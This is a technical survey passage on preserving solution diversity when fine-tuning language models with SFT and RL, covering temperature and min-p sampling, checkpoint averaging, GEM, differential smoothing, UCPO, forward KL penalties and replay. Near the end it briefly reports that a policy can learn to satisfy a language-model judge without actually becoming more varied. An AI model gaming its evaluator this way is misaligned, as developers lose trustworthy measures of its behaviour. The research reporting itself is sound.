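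Rewarding rare answers can also lead to correct guesses. If a question has 50 plausible answers, a model that keeps trying new ones will eventually reach the right one, whether or not its reasoning is valid. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. Training on the 996 questions did not meaningfully improve performance on the test sets with any of the methods, so there is no sign that the models learned skills they could use on other questions.

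Stronger evidence would be a trained model that solves new questions with valid reasoning, at a rate the base model can't approach even with many more attempts. Researchers would also need to check whether the method is new. They could look for it in a large sample of the base model's solutions, or give the base model the first step and see whether it can finish. A low probability under the base model isn't sufficient, because a familiar method in unfamiliar wording also has a low probability.

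A model may also almost never sample a solution even when it can produce every step. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model chooses each correct step with probability 0.1. The full solution appears about once in ten billion samples, so GRPO would almost certainly never find it by training on that question alone. If training on other questions rewards the same steps and raises each probability to 0.5, the solution appears about once in 1,000 samples. This transfer between questions could explain why reinforcement learning outperformed the base model early in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

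## Which methods preserve diversity, and what do they cost?

Developers can recover some lost diversity without losing accuracy. The way that takes the least compute is to average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint, which needs no further training. Raising the temperature is even simpler but usually lowers Pass@1. Changes to the training data, the loss or the reward have brought larger gains in some experiments, but mostly in small models and on puzzles where a program can recognise each solution.

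### Sampling settings

A higher temperature moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, many of which are mistakes. Min-p sampling is designed to limit these mistakes by excluding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The cutoff is lower when the model is less certain of the next token, so less likely tokens can still be sampled. With a fraction of 0.05, for example, the cutoff is 0.04 if the top token has probability 0.8, but only 0.01 if it has probability 0.2.

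Dang and colleagues tuned the temperature together with several sampling filters on GSM8K and gained almost nothing. At the last SFT checkpoint of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, min-p raised Pass@8 from 73.7% to 74.4%, while top-p lowered it to 69.4%. At the best checkpoints, no filter beat the 76.0% the model reached without one. For Gemma-2-2B, a temperature of 1.5 made success rates less extreme across problems but also raised the average error. Min-p did not solve this problem, since the best Pass@1 at any threshold was lower at a temperature of 1.6 than at 1.0.

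Zhou and Li found a more useful tradeoff on Countdown, where a program can check every answer. The table shows results for their PPO model at step 275, without a top-p filter.

| Temperature | Min-p | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | 0.277 | 0.406 | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.267 | 0.432 | 0.149 |
| 1.6 | none | 0.107 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.256 | 0.448 | 0.165 |
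| 2.0 | none | 0.009 | 0.295 | 0.147 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.238 | 0.467 | 0.194 |

At a temperature of 2.0, the model is almost useless without min-p. With min-p, Pass@64 is six points higher than at a temperature of 0.7, but Pass@1 is four points lower. The higher temperature is therefore better only for someone who draws many samples, such as 64, and can check them all.

Spreading samples over different first operations can also help. Zhou and Li divided a fixed token budget evenly among the first operations that lead to a solution, which raised coverage by 7.7 percentage points over ordinary sampling. The same procedure brought no gain at step 50, before the model had lost diversity. The method also needs a solver to identify those first operations, and such a solver already provides the solutions.

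### Averaging checkpoints

WiSE-FT originally combined a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version to make it more reliable on unfamiliar data. Dang and colleagues instead combine two checkpoints from the same SFT run:

$$w_{\text{WiSE}} = \delta\, w_0 + (1-\delta)\, w_t$$

Here $w_0$ is the early checkpoint, usually from the end of the first epoch, $w_t$ is a later one, and $\delta$ is the early checkpoint's share of the average. They tried values of $\delta$ between 0.1 and 0.9 and settled on 1/2, which worked reasonably well on every dataset. At 1/2, both Pass@1 and Pass@k kept rising as SFT went on, while the ordinary model's Pass@k fell. None of the four sampling temperatures they tried, from 0.7 to 1.6, raised an ordinary checkpoint's Pass@k to that of the final averaged model.

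A simplified calculation shows how averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint can restore Pass@k. Suppose a model's raw scores depend linearly on its weights, so that averaging the weights also averages the scores. There are two problems, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The early checkpoint assigns equal probability to both answers on each problem, while the late checkpoint assigns high probability to the correct answer on one problem and to the wrong answer on the other.

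| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 94% |
| Late | 0.95 and 0.05 | 50% | 59% |
| Averaged | 0.81 and 0.19 | 50% | 78% |

Averaging recovers about half of the lost Pass@4 because it lowers the probability that the late model assigns to its wrong answer. It leaves Pass@1 unchanged in this calculation, so the calculation doesn't explain why Pass@1 also improved in the experiments.

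Averaging also improved results when selecting one answer from many, by 5% to 7% on MATH500. WiSE-FT requires only storing an early checkpoint, and the averaged model runs as fast as the original. Dang and colleagues evaluated it by Pass@k and by selection, but did not measure answer, operation or semantic diversity. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and caution that limitations may appear at larger scale.

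Zhou and Li applied the idea to reinforcement learning but averaged only layers 20 to 28, giving equal weight to the PPO model's parameters at steps 50 and 275. The other layers kept their step-275 parameters. They chose the settings on 50 problems and tested them on 100 others, with 64 samples per problem.

| Change to the model at step 275 | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
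| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Prompt asks for a different valid method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Layers 20 to 28 averaged with step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Half of the samples drawn from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Averaging the layers raised coverage by 37%, which is outside the sampling error, without lowering accuracy. The increase in Pass@1 was within the sampling error. Drawing half of the samples from the earlier checkpoint yielded even more solutions, but it lowered Pass@1 substantially and requires running two models. The layer-averaging result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear whether averaging the same layers would work in another model.

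### More solutions per problem during SFT

If SFT narrows a model because each problem comes with one solution, adding more solutions should preserve more diversity. Zhou and Li tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown problems with one to eight solutions each, chosen to cover different first operations. For each version, they selected the checkpoint closest in validation accuracy to the late GRPO model. They drew 320 samples for each of 135 test problems.

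| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 solution per problem | 0.120 | 0.856 | 0.471 |
| SFT, 2 solutions | 0.221 | 0.893 | 0.551 |
| SFT, 4 solutions | 0.333 | 0.916 | 0.709 |
| SFT, 8 solutions | 0.293 | 0.903 | 0.766 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Coverage rose among the SFT models partly because they became more accurate. The one-solution model wrote about 38 correct expressions per problem and the eight-solution model wrote about 94, which gave it more chances to include different ones. Accuracy can't explain the difference from GRPO, because the GRPO model wrote about 137 correct expressions per problem and still found far fewer of the solutions.

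No SFT model matched GRPO's single-sample accuracy (Pass@1), even though Zhou and Li selected checkpoints to come as close as possible. The training data came from a solver that lists every solution, and no such solver exists for ordinary mathematics. The variety may not last either, since the model's responses became nearly deterministic when training continued with GRPO.

### Changing the SFT loss

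Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), changes the loss instead of the data. It matches the model's distribution $p$ to the data distribution $q$ while also rewarding high entropy. In its ideal form, this means minimising $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \gamma H(p)$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the entropy term. The solution is

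$$p_j \propto q_j^{\,1/(1+\gamma)}$$

If 90% of the examples use one method and 10% use another, cross-entropy is lowest when the model uses the methods in the same proportions. With $\gamma = 1$, the new objective is lowest when the model uses the first method 75% of the time and the second 25%.

This formula gives no probability to responses missing from the data, so it can't explain a benefit when each prompt has only one example. In that case, how training updates the model probably matters. According to *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), cross-entropy on a small dataset concentrates the model's output on the few responses in the data, while GEM makes sparser updates that preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining.

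GEM has been tested on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a wider range than most alternatives. With repeated sampling, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in code generation after training with GEM than after ordinary SFT. It often needed only half as many samples to match the ordinary SFT model. GEM also reduced forgetting of earlier abilities during fine-tuning by 83%. These results cover chat and code, so they don't show whether GEM preserves several solution methods in mathematical reasoning traces. The confidence-limiting loss by Chen and colleagues is more directly linked to Pass@k.

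### Rewarding rare correct traces

Bonuses for rare answers, Mesh Learning and Bayesian Boundary Gating all change how much weight different rollouts get in reinforcement learning. Several other methods compare the rollouts for one question and give more weight to the unusual ones.

*DRA-GRPO* (2025) compares traces by meaning. According to Shen and colleagues, it lowers the reward of redundant traces and raises that of traces with a different structure. The method resembles inverse propensity scoring, a statistical technique that weights each observation by the inverse of its probability of appearing. If trace A makes up 40% of the samples and trace B 10%, weights of 2.5 and 10 give both the same expected influence on training.

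The method was more accurate than Dr. GRPO, particularly when few responses were sampled, but this doesn't show that its strategies were more varied. Lee and colleagues found that DQO, which also rewards differences in meaning, did not increase the number of approaches a model used.

#### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues use the model's own probabilities to decide which traces are rare. They adjust the GRPO advantage $A_i$ of trace $r_i$ in opposite directions for correct and wrong traces:

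$$A_i^{\text{DS}} = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log \pi_{\text{old}}(r_i \mid x) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ +\gamma_n \log \pi_{\text{old}}(r_i \mid x) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts. The Countdown experiments use $\gamma_p = 0.03$ and $\gamma_n = 0.01$. A correct trace with a log-probability of −20 gets a bonus of 0.6, and a less likely one at −60 gets 1.8. Wrong traces with the same log-probabilities lose 0.2 and 0.6. Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the formula as written also tends to favour longer correct traces.

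Their theory applies the correction to a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If every correct trace is known, a reward of $1 - \gamma \log \pi_{\text{base}}$ for correct traces leads to

$$\pi^*(r) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(r)^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}$$

among them. Suppose A starts ten times as likely as B. An ordinary KL penalty preserves that ratio, $\gamma = \beta/2$ reduces it to about 3.2, and $\gamma = \beta$ makes the two equally likely. Gai and colleagues also prove that a bonus for correct traces alone can do at least as well as one for all traces on both accuracy and diversity. (As printed, their inequality for diversity points the other way, presumably by mistake.)

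In mathematics experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, differential smoothing improved on GRPO by 0.2% to 2.9% at Pass@1 and by 0.5% to 6.7% at Pass@64. It matched GRPO's Pass@64 with only 16 samples. GRPO scored 9.5 points above the base model at Pass@1 but 3.8 points below it at Pass@8192, whereas differential smoothing scored above the base model at both, by 12.7 and 1.6 points.

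These results show better problem coverage, but Gai and colleagues did not count the different solutions to each problem. The bonus also can't reward a correct trace that never appears among the rollouts.

A simpler entropy bonus, which encourages variety in all traces, helped only on the tasks with the most correct solutions per problem. It lowered Pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which average 1.5 correct solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which average 3.7. It raised Pass@8 by 1.0% on a three-number version of Countdown, which averages 6.5, and by 3.4% on the full version, which averages 15.7. This pattern rests on only four tasks, but it is plausible because extra variety is more likely to lead to a correct solution when a problem has more of them.

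#### An equal share for every correct solution

Lochab and colleagues aim for a policy that produces only correct solutions, each with the same probability. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a penalty to GRPO when the correct solutions have unequal probabilities. UCPO moves some of the advantage from common correct responses to rare ones, while keeping the total advantage of the correct responses the same.

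One argument for spreading probability evenly across correct solutions is robustness. Suppose a problem has four correct solutions and a change in the task rules out one of them. A policy that uses each a quarter of the time still succeeds 75% of the time, whichever solution is lost, while a policy that uses one solution 97% of the time and the others 1% each could drop to 3% if it loses its main solution. Lochab and colleagues prove that the even spread maximizes the worst-case success rate.

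Their second argument is weaker. They state that the even spread also maximises expected reward plus a small entropy bonus. The actual maximum gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\tau$ is the size of the bonus, so wrong outputs always keep some probability. It approaches the even spread over correct solutions only as $\tau$ approaches zero.

UCPO improved Pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks for three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while Pass@1 stayed competitive. The largest gain was 10 percentage points in Pass@64 on AIME24, or three problems. The diversity of equations within correct solutions rose by up to 45%. This is better evidence of diversity than Pass@k alone because it covers only correct solutions, although different equations don't always mean different approaches. Spreading probability evenly across correct solutions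 also depends on what counts as one solution. If every distinct text counts, a method that can be phrased in ten times as many ways as another gets ten times the probability.

### A different penalty for leaving the starting model

The usual KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model by averaging over traces from the policy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, average over traces from the reference model instead:

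$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_r \pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}$$

This version is called forward KL, and the usual one is called reverse KL. Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. The table shows the size of each penalty as the policy's probability of writing B falls toward zero.

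| Policy's probability of B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.79 |

Reverse KL can't exceed 0.47 as B disappears, while forward KL grows without limit. Penalties that rise sharply when a trace is lost are called mass-covering. Li and colleagues also test Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative that stays finite.

The claim that reverse KL actively narrows the policy doesn't follow from the formula. In the bandit analysed by Dang and colleagues, a policy that converges with this penalty keeps the correct traces in their original proportions. But reverse KL has a practical weakness, because developers estimate it from the policy's own rollouts, and a trace that the policy has stopped producing no longer affects the estimate.

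Li and colleagues apply the new penalty only to problems that the reference model almost always solves, which they identify before training by sampling several responses to each problem. They train on these problems with the penalty alone, computed from stored correct responses, and on the rest with the reward alone. With forward KL, training on the solved problems amounts to SFT on the reference model's own solutions.

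The stored data contain one response per mastered problem, so this training directly rehearses only one solution to each. If it also preserves alternative solutions, that must be because the responses vary across problems.

Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The new penalties improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k over GRPO in mathematics and writing database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, forward KL produced several styles of solution, while reverse KL produced one. The new penalties require extra sampling before training, but developers don't have to run a reference model during training.

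### Replaying one example of each solution

Every method that reweights rollouts depends on the model continuing to sample the rare solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues remove this dependence by storing solutions as the model finds them. When a correct output belongs to a new solution mode, the training program saves one example of it, up to 16 modes per problem. It then keeps training on the saved examples with the loss

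$$L_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{-\log \pi_\theta(e_j \mid x)}{n_j}$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are the saved examples for problem $x$, one for each mode, and $n_j$ is the number of tokens in $e_j$. A mode that the model found once counts as much as one it found a thousand times. For two stored one-token answers, the loss is 2.31 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when both are 0.5.

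Adding this loss to MaxRL gives Re:Max, and adding it to Dr. GRPO gives Re:Dr. The table shows the effect of replay on the first level of ModeBench. PCMD is the probability that two correct outputs belong to different modes.

| Model | Replay added to | Change in Pass@8 (points) | Change in PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. GRPO | +33.7 | +0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MaxRL | +30.7 | +0.300 |
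| Falcon3-1B | Dr. GRPO | +44.2 | +0.271 |
| Falcon3-1B | MaxRL | +13.3 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. GRPO | +27.9 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MaxRL | +15.4 | +0.088 |

The gains in accuracy are large partly because the ordinary runs had little to learn from. In Python, only 1.5% of Dr. GRPO's groups for the smallest model contained both correct and wrong outputs, so the rest gave no reward signal. Replay still updates the model in those steps.

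Giving each mode equal weight seems to matter more for diversity than for accuracy. When d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted the stored modes by how often the model had found them, eight samples from the smallest model contained 0.32 fewer additional solutions on average. Pass@8 was one point lower, which is well within the sampling error.

#### Comparison with rival methods

d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained the smallest model with several rival methods. Averaged over the five domains, Re:Max raised PCMD by 0.320 compared with Dr. GRPO. GAPO, which adjusts rewards by how common each solution is within the group, raised it by 0.225. SetPO, which rewards a rollout for adding semantic variety to its group, raised it by 0.066, and UCPO by no more than 0.02.

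The ranking of methods varied by task. GAPO had its largest gain on PantryPlan, where it raised PCMD by 0.653. SetPO hardly changed diversity in Python but raised Pass@8 there from 33.8% to 83.4%. The methods compared with Re:Max were not tuned for ModeBench, so better settings might narrow the gap.

RLEP-Dr, a competing method, replays past successes in proportion to their frequency. Its original version used a fixed collection with barely more than one mode per problem. Switching to a collection that grew during training raised its PCMD from 0.004 to 0.133, compared with 0.372 for Re:Dr. A fair part of Re:Dr's advantage over the original version therefore came from having more solutions to replay.

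A strong KL penalty was sometimes a better choice than Re:Dr. The table compares Re:Dr with Dr. GRPO plus a KL penalty of 0.3 in two domains.

| Domain | Method | Pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 82.5% | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Re:Dr | 79.7% | 0.557 |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 20.7% | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Re:Dr | 81.6% | 0.039 |

The untrained model already chose varied ingredients in PantryPlan, with a PCMD of 0.91, so the penalty preserved that variety by keeping the trained model close to it. In MathIR, the penalty kept the model from learning to solve most of the equations. Replay can add solutions that were rare in the starting model, but only if the model finds them at least once.

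#### A larger model

d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters, once per method and domain.

| Domain | Pass@8, MaxRL | Pass@8, Re:Max | PCMD, MaxRL | PCMD, Re:Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 63.1% | 80.5% | 0.001 | 0.138 |
| Graph colouring | 39.6% | 81.8% | 0.055 | 0.353 |
| MathIR | 0% | 74.4% | undefined | 0.017 |
| PantryPlan | 76.0% | 77.9% | 0.384 | 0.348 |

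In MathIR, the MaxRL model stopped solving any problems, although the untrained model had a Pass@8 of 22.7%. Replay prevented this, but the model still used almost the same solution every time. In PantryPlan, both methods ended below the untrained model's 88%. Replay evidently helps most when ordinary training goes badly.

The variety was also useful in the smaller experiments. The researchers removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of eight earlier answers still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left, which is the kind of robustness that Lochab and colleagues argue for.

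Replay adds computation because the model has to score the stored examples at each update. It also needs a program that assigns each correct output to a mode. A program that checks only the final answer would assign every correct solution to a GSM8K problem to the same mode, so only one would be saved. A language-model judge could group solutions by approach instead, but Lee and colleagues found that a policy can learn to satisfy such a judge without becoming more varied. ModeBench avoids this problem by asking for answers without reasoning, so its results provide little evidence about reasoning traces.

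### Can we rank the methods?

These experiments don't support a single ranking, because they use different models, tasks and definitions of diversity.

| Method | Largest model | Main evidence of diversity |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 7 billion | Pass@k |
| Layer averaging | 3 billion | Solution coverage on Countdown |
| SFT on several solutions | 3 billion | Solution coverage on Countdown |
| GEM | 70 billion | Success with repeated sampling |
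| Differential smoothing | 8 billion | Pass@k |
| Mass-covering divergences | 32 billion | Pass@k |
| UCPO | 7 billion | Pass@k and different equations |
| Re:Max | 7 billion, mostly up to 3 billion | PCMD on ModeBench |

Unlike Pass@k, solution coverage and PCMD count alternative solutions, but only on puzzles. None of these experiments used a validated judge to count approaches in written mathematics. Lee and colleagues did use one for DQO and DIVER.

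The gains also depend on the baseline. Re:Max's improvements in Pass@8 look much larger than those from differential smoothing, but many of the ModeBench baselines had nearly stopped learning. Stopping ordinary training earlier might have produced some of the same improvement, as it did for Pass@32 in Song and colleagues' experiments.

For someone with an existing SFT model, WiSE-FT is the easiest method to try because it needs only two saved checkpoints and one evaluation. For reinforcement learning, replay suits problems where a program can tell different solutions apart. Differential smoothing and mass-covering divergences need only a check of the final answer, so they also work for ordinary mathematics. A fair comparison would train the same model using each method with the same amount of computation, tune all the methods equally, and count approaches with a judge that wasn't used in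 training.
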